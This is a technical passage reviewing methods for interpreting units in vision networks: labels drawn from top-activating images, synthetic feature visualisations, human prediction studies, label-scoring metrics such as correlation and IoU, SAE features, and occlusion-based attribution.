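A polysemantic unit might have an activation of about 10 for cat faces and about 6 for the fronts of cars. If the dataset has 300 images of cat faces and 900 of car fronts, the top 300 images all show cats, although three quarters of the images that activate the unit show cars. The label "cat face" would fit every top image that anyone is likely to look at. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that a unit's top nine images, which are commonly used to study it, may reflect only one of the many types of feature that activate it.

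If several concepts activate a unit about equally, its top images are a mixture of them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports neurons whose four top images have unrelated meanings. A researcher can at least see from such a mixture that a single concept may not explain the unit, but may still invent something that the images have in common.

A mixture can also come from a single concept with several appearances. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes the output unit for "grocery store", which must respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. "Grocery store" is the right label for this unit, but if its top images happened to show only vegetables, people would probably call it "produce".

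### Choosing the word

A person or model has to describe what the top images share, and the most familiar word may be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary unit that is active only for pets. Its top images show dogs and cats, so a rater would accept the label "animal" for all of them. The rater never sees the photographs of bears or flamingos that would show the label is too broad, because those don't activate the unit.

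People also find patterns in images or sentences that have nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by mixing in sets of ten random sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 52% of these sets, and both did in 14%. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they recorded, with one recording 23 in 40 sets and another 40 in 25 sets. Still, they agreed on a pattern far more often for top sentences than for random ones. Most of those patterns were really in the sentences, but it was a mistake to assume that the unit detects them.

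A language model can also mislabel a unit when it works only from image captions. In one experiment in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model labels a unit from captions of image patches, each paired with the unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. For one unit, a green leaf and a blue and white sky both scored 6, a grassy field scored 5, and birds' feathers scored 3. A language model could reasonably label this unit "nature". If the unit actually responds to smooth surfaces, the model is unlikely to produce that label, because these captions don't mention smoothness.

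A written description loses some information even when the model writing it has seen the images. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra also described each feature from its top images. It picked the more activating bird photograph 62.8% of the time using only these descriptions, and 66.3% of the time using the top images themselves.

### What top images are good for

Top images are still useful. Once someone has recorded a unit's activations, finding its top images only takes sorting. They are also a good source of hypotheses, including ones nobody had thought of. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that just looking at the top images for SAE features revealed differences between vision models that would be hard to detect in other ways. TCAV, by contrast, can only test for concepts that someone has already chosen. Even the label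 "monarch butterfly" was a sensible first guess about the AlexNet unit, and Gale and colleagues used it to decide which photographs to check next.

Top images have an advantage over images generated to activate a unit because a network may process generated images differently from photographs. Top images are ordinary photographs, so they automatically pass the check for this problem proposed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), but the paper's theoretical results on the limits of generated images also apply to top images. People who control a network can also alter its top images deliberately. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2024), and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

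Top images may work better for units with a single meaning, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to provide. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a small automated evaluation in which a model classified 74% of 100 SAE features as interpretable, compared with 28% of 100 neurons. The model was given generated images, so this is only indirect evidence about top images. A single meaning also removes only the problem of hidden concepts. The bird-tail feature came from an SAE, and its top images still fitted several labels.

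This matters less when the distinctions are coarser. ImageNet's categories are mostly easier to tell apart than bird species, and for features of the same network on ImageNet, GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly 74.7% of the time from top images alone. Adding low-activation images raised this to 76.9% and takes almost no extra work, since they come from the other end of the same sorted list.

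## Do pictures of what a unit prefers help people predict its behaviour?

Photographs can separate two candidate concepts only if the dataset happens to contain one without the other. Feature visualisation gets around this by generating a new picture that activates the unit strongly. It usually starts from random noise. Write f(x) for the unit's activation on image x. The method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect f(x), moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times:

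x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

The number η sets the size of each step. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this method finds a local maximum, so a very different picture might activate the unit even more.

Following this recipe literally produces pictures full of fine-grained noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe these patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Researchers therefore add regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps the picture readable. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the picture a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger option is to search over the inputs of an image generator, which draws the picture. This gives the most realistic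 results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed constraints may add biases too.

### The argument that synthetic pictures isolate causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimising a picture to activate a unit helps separate what causes the activation from what merely correlates with the cause. For one unit of InceptionV1, the photographs that activated it most suggested animal faces, while the synthetic picture suggested snouts. For another unit, the photographs suggested baseballs and the synthetic picture suggested stripes.

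One of the toy units from earlier responds only to snouts, so drawing eyes doesn't raise its activation and the optimisation isn't pushed to draw them. The picture for the fur unit should show fur and no snout, whereas ordinary photographs of dogs don't distinguish the two units.

A single picture can still mislead, because a unit that responds to a snout or eyes may reach its maximum with only one of them in view. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by generating several pictures at once and rewarding differences between them. For one unit, a single picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the more varied pictures had no eyes, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it most included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But the researchers also note that rewarding differences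 can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

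People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with no reference images, so the synthetic images helped. With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly 92% of the time and were faster and more confident. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for both experts and lay people, and even for units that researchers had hand-picked as interpretable.

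Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, which seems right. A bigger problem is that this test can't settle the argument about causes. If the strongly activating photograph shows a dog's face and the other shows a bus, someone who thinks the unit detects eyes gives the same answer as someone who thinks it detects snouts. The test addresses the presence claim, while the argument for synthetic pictures is closer to the removal claim.

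### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

After comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group designed a test that involves an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how covering part of the image affects its activation.

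They used 18 units of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, they took photographs that activated it very strongly and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried all possible positions and kept two copies of each photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For a snout unit, that should be the copy where the snout is still visible.

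Each crowdworker saw one of five kinds of reference images, all of them strongly activating:

| Condition | Reference images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | nine generated pictures | 67% |
| Natural | nine top photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | five top photographs and four generated pictures | 66–67% |
| Blurred | nine top photographs, blurred except for the patch that best preserved the activation | 66–67% |
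| None | no reference images | 60% |

In total, 323 crowdworkers took part. The researchers analysed the answers of 50 people per condition who had passed checks for attention and understanding. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, the synthetic pictures had a utility of seven percentage points, or about one more correct answer per person out of 18 questions.

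People without reference images could still beat chance because some guesses are better than others. The researchers calculated how well simple rules that ignore the unit would do. Picking the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time. So did picking the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. Picking the copy that kept the centre of the image visible did less well, as did picking the one that kept the most eye-catching (salient) part visible. The reference images therefore gave people an advantage of only about four percentage points over the two best rules.

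The saliency rule matched people's answers more closely than any other rule the researchers could compare trial by trial, perhaps because people often went by what stood out in the photograph. But units also tend to respond to things that stand out, so someone who understood the unit would often give the same answers as the rule.

### Pictures, viewers, units or photographs?

People could have done badly on this test for several reasons that have nothing to do with the synthetic pictures.

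Careless participants probably don't explain the result. Two of the researchers answered all the questions and were only one to six percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers. The researchers also repeated the 2020 test with crowdworkers, who were 84% accurate with photographs and 65% accurate with synthetic pictures, so people recruited this way can use reference images when the question is easier.

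Some of the units may be hard to understand from any set of pictures. Participants did well on a unit in a late layer that seemed to respond to something yellow and black, but clearly worse than chance on one in an early layer. For most units, they were close to chance or just above it. Nine accurate pictures may still not help if a unit responds to several unrelated things, or to a texture people barely notice.

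Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, and this difference varied a lot between photographs. The square covers about 16% of the image, so in some close-ups it will hide a dog's snout and eyes together. Someone who wrongly thinks a snout unit detects eyes would still pick the right copy. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size limits how precisely the test can cover the relevant part of the image.

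The experiment is evidence against a special advantage for synthetic pictures. It doesn't show that these units are incomprehensible or that any particular label is wrong. All groups answered questions about the same units and the same covered photographs, so difficult units or photographs can't explain why synthetic pictures did no better than natural ones, unless they made the test too hard for a real advantage to show. Missing location information is also a less likely explanation, because the blurred photographs showed people which patch mattered and still didn't help more.

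Synthetic pictures may help little because the network processes them differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, whose correct labels are known. A good synthetic picture for "cat" should activate many of the same hidden units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a photograph were about as dissimilar to those for its own category's synthetic picture as to those for photographs of other categories. The similarity increased only in the last third.

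The paper also proves that knowing which images activate a unit most and least isn't enough to predict its other activations. For nearly any unit, there could be another with the same two extreme images that responds very differently to other images. Real units must be more predictable than this worst case, since people did beat chance. But the result means a synthetic picture can't guarantee that a label is right, and the paper recommends using such pictures for exploration, not confirmation.

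### Larger and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks using the easier test with two different photographs. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None of the networks had units easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for all nine. Synthetic pictures were less helpful in every network the researchers made them for.

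They then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by asking people to judge photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance. This fits the earlier evidence that a unit's top images reveal little about its moderate activations. The 82% from 2020 also looks less impressive, because it applies only to the extremes.

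Testing every unit of a single network this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Write s⁺(q) for the average similarity of a test photograph q to the strongly activating reference images, and s⁻(q) for its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q₁ is the correct choice and q₂ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

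p = σ(α[(s⁺(q₁) − s⁻(q₁)) − (s⁺(q₂) − s⁻(q₂))])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. The average of p over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. It also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. The researchers applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. In a small exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not score systematically higher than the original units. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Complete or Sparse* (2026).

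A high score shows that a unit's top images look like each other and unlike its bottom images. The calculation uses no hypothesis about what activates the unit, but it reproduces people's results well. A unit whose top images all show dogs' faces can therefore get a high score whether it responds to snouts, eyes or fur.

### What the 2026 follow-up changes

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can partly solve the two-photograph test by elimination. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about what it responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. People could apparently rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher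 than this transformer in the 2023 study, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order. The covered-patch test avoids this problem because it shows no weakly activating images.

Colin and colleagues also designed a test in which people click where they think an SAE feature is active in a new photograph. To help them decide, they see a synthetic picture, nine top images, and heatmaps of where the feature is active in those images. The researchers compared six vision transformers on a scale where 50 is chance. The highest median score was 86, for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and the lowest was 71, for DINOv2, which learned without labels. Yet people were most confident about DINOv2's features when describing features in words. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions tended to score higher.

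People often seem to be able to tell where a feature will be active, at least when the explanation includes heatmaps. But the correct answers in this test also came from a heatmap, which only estimates where the activation comes from. And because everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, the results don't show whether the synthetic picture helped.

Neither this study nor the ones on scale repeated the covered-patch test, so that test's result still comes from only 18 units of one old network and one way of generating pictures. Newer kinds of synthetic pictures may help more. Gu and colleagues made some by turning a feature up and down, and these slightly improved a language model's predictions.

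## How well must a label predict the unit's activations?

The presence claim is that a unit is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. It predicts the unit's activity on every image, not only those that activate the unit most, so anyone who knows which photographs show snouts can check the label "snout" against all of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that almost all published methods for testing a label against a unit's activations fit one framework, which they call NeuronEval. It needs two lists with one number per image. List a holds the unit's activations, and list c records whether the concept is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A score is a formula that compares a with c.

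The values in c can come from an annotated dataset, from paid raters, or from a model such as SigLIP. The lists can also have one entry per pixel, as in Network Dissection, or one per image patch. Scoring should use different images from those used to produce the label. Otherwise, a label that fits only the quirks of the original images will score too well.

### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

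Three of the common scores need yes-or-no values, so researchers first choose a threshold and call an image active if the unit's activation reaches it. They then count images:

- Recall is the share of active images that contain the concept.
- Precision is the share of images containing the concept that are active.
- IoU is the number of images that are active and contain the concept, divided by the number that are active or contain it (or both).

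Many readers will expect the opposite definitions of recall and precision, which Gale and colleagues use in their study of monarch butterflies. Papers use both conventions, so it helps to check which one a paper follows before comparing numbers.

Correlation needs no threshold. Write μ for the average of a list and σ for its standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. Then

correlation = average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c).

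It is 1 if the activations rise and fall exactly in line with the concept, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The imaginary unit that is active only for pets shows how these scores differ. Given six photographs, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
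| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | undefined |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", although it is too broad, and the labels "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU or correlation. (The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label applies to all six photographs and so can't predict any difference between them.)

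Raters who judge whether a label fits a unit's top images are measuring recall. This takes little work because nobody has to look at the other images, but it's also why a rater would accept "animal" for the pets unit.

IoU still depends on the threshold. Even a perfect label gets a low IoU if far more images contain the concept than count as active, as with the unit for walls in Network Dissection.

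### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested which scores were reliable. They took labels that fit their units well, deliberately made the labels worse, and checked whether each score fell.

The missing-labels test marks the concept as absent in a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the images that contain it. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test randomly marks other images as containing the concept until the number of marked images has roughly doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. Both tests rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and count only drops of at least 0.001. To pass, a score must drop for more than 90% of units in each test.

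They tried 18 scores on units from vision and language networks, including output units, hidden units and probes, and also on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for the real units:

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
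| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only the last five passed. F1 is 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for c varies. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, so adding the same constant to every activation changes it, even though the label is no better or worse.

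Recall scores 0% with extra labels because marking more images as containing the concept never removes the label from an active image, so recall can only stay the same or rise. Precision hardly changes when labels are missing, because removing half of them at random takes the label from about half of the active images that had it and about half of the inactive ones, which leaves the ratio between the two nearly the same.

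The researchers describe the two tests as a minimum requirement, like checking that a thermometer goes up when it gets hotter, so a score can pass both and still be poor. They also compared scores more directly on units whose correct label they knew, such as a classifier's output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how reliably the correct pairs came out on top, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while IoU got 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation probably beats IoU because it keeps the full range of activations, whereas IoU needs a threshold, and it's hard to find one that suits every unit. This ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests because hidden units may behave differently from output units.

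### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that most concepts are absent from most images. Imagine a unit that is active exactly when a concept is present, and a label that is too broad because it applies to twice as many images as it should. The correct label would score 1 on every measure. The broad label scores as follows:

| Share of images with the concept | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
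| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, the broad label disagrees with the unit on only one image in a thousand, so its accuracy is 0.999. AUC is the chance that a random active image has a higher value in c than a random inactive one, with ties counting half, and it is also close to 1 for the broad label when the concept is rare. IoU excludes images that are neither active nor contain the concept, so it stays at 0.50 however rare the concept is.

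This matters in practice because each ImageNet category makes up about 0.1% of a balanced set of ImageNet photographs, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) training pushes features to activate rarely.

A good formula can also fail because of how researchers choose the images. Top-and-random sampling, a popular shortcut, uses half top images and half random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 of each, the correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9% when they used the whole dataset. If a label wrongly applies to an extra 0.1% of images, the chance that 25 random images include even one of these mistakes is only about 2.5%. The test therefore relies mostly on top images and has the same bias towards broad labels as recall.

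Tests on generated images tend to err in the other direction and favour labels that are too narrow.

### Rating labels beyond the top images

Correlation needs a value of c for every image in the dataset, and collecting these values from people is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that rating 50,000 images for one label costs about $600. Human ratings are also unreliable, since the researchers estimated that crowdworkers were wrong about 23% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images contained a concept, one rater with this error rate would find about 39 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

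They used importance sampling, which cut the number of images raters had to judge by a factor of about 13. The formula for correlation is an average over images, and most images contribute almost nothing to it. So they showed raters mainly the images likely to contribute most, those where both the activation and the concept's presence are far from average. The concept's presence isn't known before the study, so they estimated it with SigLIP. To avoid missing images that SigLIP gets wrong, they drew a fifth of the sample uniformly at random. They then reweighted the answers. If an image was ten times as likely to be in the sample as it would have been under uniform sampling, its contribution counted a tenth as much.

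To handle noise in the ratings, the researchers replaced majority voting with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. Suppose the starting estimate is 5% and each rater is wrong 23% of the time. If three raters all say the concept is present, the probability rises to 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it rises to only 15%. A majority vote would record a yes in both cases. The researchers also tried starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 5%, which was more accurate in their trials.

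The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. That gave 1,000 pairs of a unit and a label. For each pair, three raters judged 180 images, at a total cost of $2,160. (An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used fewer raters and images, so its figures differ.) Every label was limited to a single concept or description. These are the average correlations over both networks:

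| Method | Ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates | Ratings with a fixed 5% start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

INVERT chooses a label from annotated images using a variant of AUC. The two methods that rely on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, didn't beat the simpler ones. The researchers think this is because these two methods concentrate on the images that activate the unit most, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more.

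Linear explanations understandably do well on this test, since the method tries to predict all of a unit's activations. But their lead is less certain than it looks in the left-hand column. These linear explanations also used SigLIP to find their labels, so any consistent mistakes by SigLIP could raise their score. With the fixed start, their lead over CLIP-Dissect is small and not statistically significant in either network.

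### What a correlation of 0.2 could mean

The highest average correlation that any of the five methods reached was 0.2. A label with that correlation accounts for only 4% of the variation in a unit's activation (0.2 squared). This low result could have several causes.

Noisy ratings explain part of the gap. Crowdworkers in the study often disagreed with each other, and random errors in c pull a correlation towards zero. However, *Beyond Top Activations* also reports an automated version in which SigLIP, rather than human raters, supplied all of c. Linear explanations limited to one concept scored 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer. SigLIP makes mistakes too, but it both found the labels and evaluated them, which should have raised the scores. They were still low, so noise from human raters probably doesn't account for most of the gap.

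The labels could also be poor because the methods missed a better phrase. The same automated test provides some evidence for this. The linear method scored 0.24 for ResNet-50 when it learned its concepts from SigLIP and 0.18 when it learned them from annotated data, so the choice of concepts matters. Nobody knows how much higher a perfect search would score.

Other units may be impossible to describe well enough with a short phrase. One ResNet-50 unit was active for both trains and invertebrates, so any single concept will miss one or the other. Using linear explanations that combine several concepts raised the automated score from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50, and from 0.30 to 0.35 for the transformer. In the human study, a few of the transformer's units had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. So the procedure can produce high scores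 when a unit is simple.

Finally, correlation can be low for a rare concept even if the label is good. Suppose that a unit's activation is on average 5 points higher when a concept is present, and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is 0.83 if 10% of images contain the concept, but 0.16 if only 0.1% do. In both cases, an image with the concept would almost always activate the unit more than an image without it. But when the concept is rare, nearly all of the variation comes from small fluctuations among images without the concept, which the label doesn't explain.

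No single correlation can therefore serve as a pass mark. It's more informative to compare a label's score with those of rival labels for the same unit, and to look at the images where its predictions are wrong. In the rare-concept example, the label's score of 0.16 could be good enough for someone who wants to find images of the concept, but not for someone who wants to know everything the unit does.

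### Scores for SAE features

SAE features should do better if each one tracks only one concept. In September 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tested this with an automated score borrowed from research on language models. The test cuts each photograph into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model describes every patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and writes a label. It then receives the label and the captions for ten new images, five top images and five random ones. From these it predicts the feature's activation on each of the 160 patches, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

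The researchers trained three types of SAE on each of three vision networks and applied them to three sets of photographs. In each of the 27 combinations, they scored the 200 features with the highest average activation, leaving out those that were active too rarely. These are the average scores:

| Type of SAE | Share of features active at once | Range of average scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
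| TopK, which keeps only the largest activations | 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

The standard SAEs here had half of their features active at any time, so their scores may not carry over to SAEs with only a few active features. The matching-pursuit SAEs were much sparser and usually scored higher, though the table can't show whether sparsity was the reason.

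Several checks suggest that the score is meaningful. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one of the SAEs, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. They also asked people to label two features, one for branches and one for water, and to predict their activations. Across 14 images, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the 16 people whose answers the researchers kept. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also scored higher than the average person, with 0.66 compared with 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 compared with 0.63 for water.

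Still, a low score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is hard to interpret. The captions may have left out the property that matters, or the language model may have guessed badly. A high score isn't conclusive either, because half of the images are top images. Correlation failed the extra-labels test with this sampling method, so labels that are too broad may score well. Because of the sampling, these scores also aren't directly comparable with the 0.2 from the human study.

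A label can predict a unit's activations well on the test images and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. For example, the unit mentioned earlier was as active for a blue and white sky as for a green leaf. The language model labelled it as responding to green vegetation, and the label still scored 0.76, well above average.

Whether SAEs help depends on the measure. On bird photographs, SAE features from the final layer of DINOv2 had a label-based score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the network's original units. But the original units did better on the Monosemanticity Score, another common measure, which uses no labels and measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. Across the 27 combinations, the label-based score did not correlate strongly with this or any other standard measure the researchers tried. "Interpretable" apparently means different things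 depending on the measure, and a high score on one of these other measures can't replace a test of the label itself.

### When the confounder scores as well as the concept

Even an accurate score on thousands of images has trouble with a concept that nearly always comes with another. Return to the 200 photographs of dogs' heads, of which 190 show both eyes and a snout, six only a snout and four only eyes. Put them in a dataset of 10,000 images whose other 9,800 show neither, and suppose that the unit is a perfect snout detector. "Snout" then scores 1 on every measure, and "eyes" does nearly as well:

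| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| snout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| eyes | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that their tests cover this kind of mistake. They reason that if a label names something that merely accompanies the real cause, some images will contain it without activating the unit, which makes the label too broad. This is right as long as the dataset has enough of these images, but here it has only four. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones and scatters them at random, whereas a confounder's few errors all occur in unusual photographs.

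The gap between the two labels is also smaller than the measurement error. Suppose the rater or model that supplies c misses 10% of snouts but only 2% of eyes, because eyes are easier to spot. The IoU then falls to 0.90 for "snout" and 0.93 for "eyes", so the wrong label scores higher.

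## Which part of an image switches the unit on?

If two labels fit the same photographs equally well, changing the photographs can show which label is right. Hiding the snouts should lower a snout detector's activation, while hiding the eyes should make no difference. This tests the removal claim, and it works even if every dog in the dataset shows both parts.

### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest way to do this is an occlusion test, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Zeiler and Fergus with introducing for convolutional networks. It slides a small patch across the image and records, at each position p,

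drop(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered).

Here f can be a category's score or a unit's activation. Plotting the drops gives a heatmap of the places that matter.

The choice of f determines what the heatmap shows. Zhou and colleagues used a category's score as f. They deleted objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of bedrooms. So beds matter for the "bedroom" score, but this doesn't show which hidden units respond to beds.

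For each hidden unit, one study took the photographs that activated the unit most and covered part of each with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time to make about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. It recorded how much the unit's activation changed for each copy, which gave a heatmap for each photograph. It then lined up the heatmaps on the spot where the unit was most active and averaged them.

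One study found that units in a late layer used only a small part of their receptive field, while units in an early layer used nearly all of it, about 18 pixels out of a width of 19. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) calls the part that matters the effective receptive field, and finds that influence is strongest in the middle and fades outwards roughly like a bell curve.

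Averaging heatmaps over many photographs shows how large a region affects the unit, but labelling the unit requires a heatmap for each photograph, and patch size then becomes a problem. An 11-pixel patch might hide only a nostril, so a snout detector might barely react, while a patch big enough to hide the whole snout will often hide part of the eyes as well.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss the cause altogether. Take three of the toy units from earlier and a photograph of a dog's face, for which all three have an activation of 1:

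| The unit responds to | Drop with the snout hidden | Drop with the eyes hidden | Drop with both hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a snout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a snout and eyes together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a snout or eyes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The heatmap for the snout-or-eyes unit is blank because hiding either part leaves the other in view. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares occlusion with Shapley values, which divide the credit among the parts by averaging the drop from removing each one over every possible order of removal. Occlusion measures the drop only when everything else is still there. The Shapley values for the snout-or-eyes unit are 1/2 for each part, which at least shows that both matter. But the snout-and-eyes unit has the same values, so here the separate drops from hiding the snout, the eyes, and both together are more informative than the averages. With dozens of regions instead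 of two, there are too many combinations to try, so the ones to test have to be chosen without knowing which will be informative.

### VisionLogic: blurring boxes until the unit switches off

VisionLogic, a method by Geng and colleagues, uses a heatmap to guess which part of an image switches a unit on, and gives a yes-or-no answer. It works on the units that feed the network's last step.

To get a yes-or-no answer, it first needs a threshold that turns the unit into a predicate. For each category, Geng and colleagues collect the training photographs for which the unit was selected, meaning that it was among the units they had to add up to reproduce the network's prediction. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x. The threshold is the lowest activation in this collection:

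T = min a(x), over the category's photographs for which the unit was selected.

If a unit was selected for three photographs of jays, with activations of 2.1, 3.4 and 5.0, its threshold for "jay" is the lowest of these, 2.1, and the predicate is true of any image that activates the unit at least that strongly. The same unit can have a different threshold for "vulture", because it might track different concepts in different categories. Some units contribute through negative activations, and for those the rule is reversed. When a unit was selected for a new photograph and already had a threshold for that category, it passed the threshold 97–99% of the time.

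The method then looks for a region that makes the predicate true in a particular photograph:

1. Compute a heatmap with Grad-CAM, aimed at the unit instead of at a category's score.
2. Find the areas where the heatmap is at least 60% of its maximum, and draw the tightest possible box around each one.
3. Blur everything inside the boxes and run the network again.
4. If the predicate is still true, lower the cut-off by five percentage points and try again, down to 10%.
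5. If none of these attempts works, start over with a heatmap from another method, Score-CAM.

Grad-CAM starts from the grids of numbers in a late layer. Write A_k(u) for the value of channel k at position u. The method calculates how a small increase in the channel would affect the unit, averages this over positions to get a weight γ_k, and adds up the weighted grids:

γ_k = average over u of ∂a/∂A_k(u),  heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k γ_k A_k).

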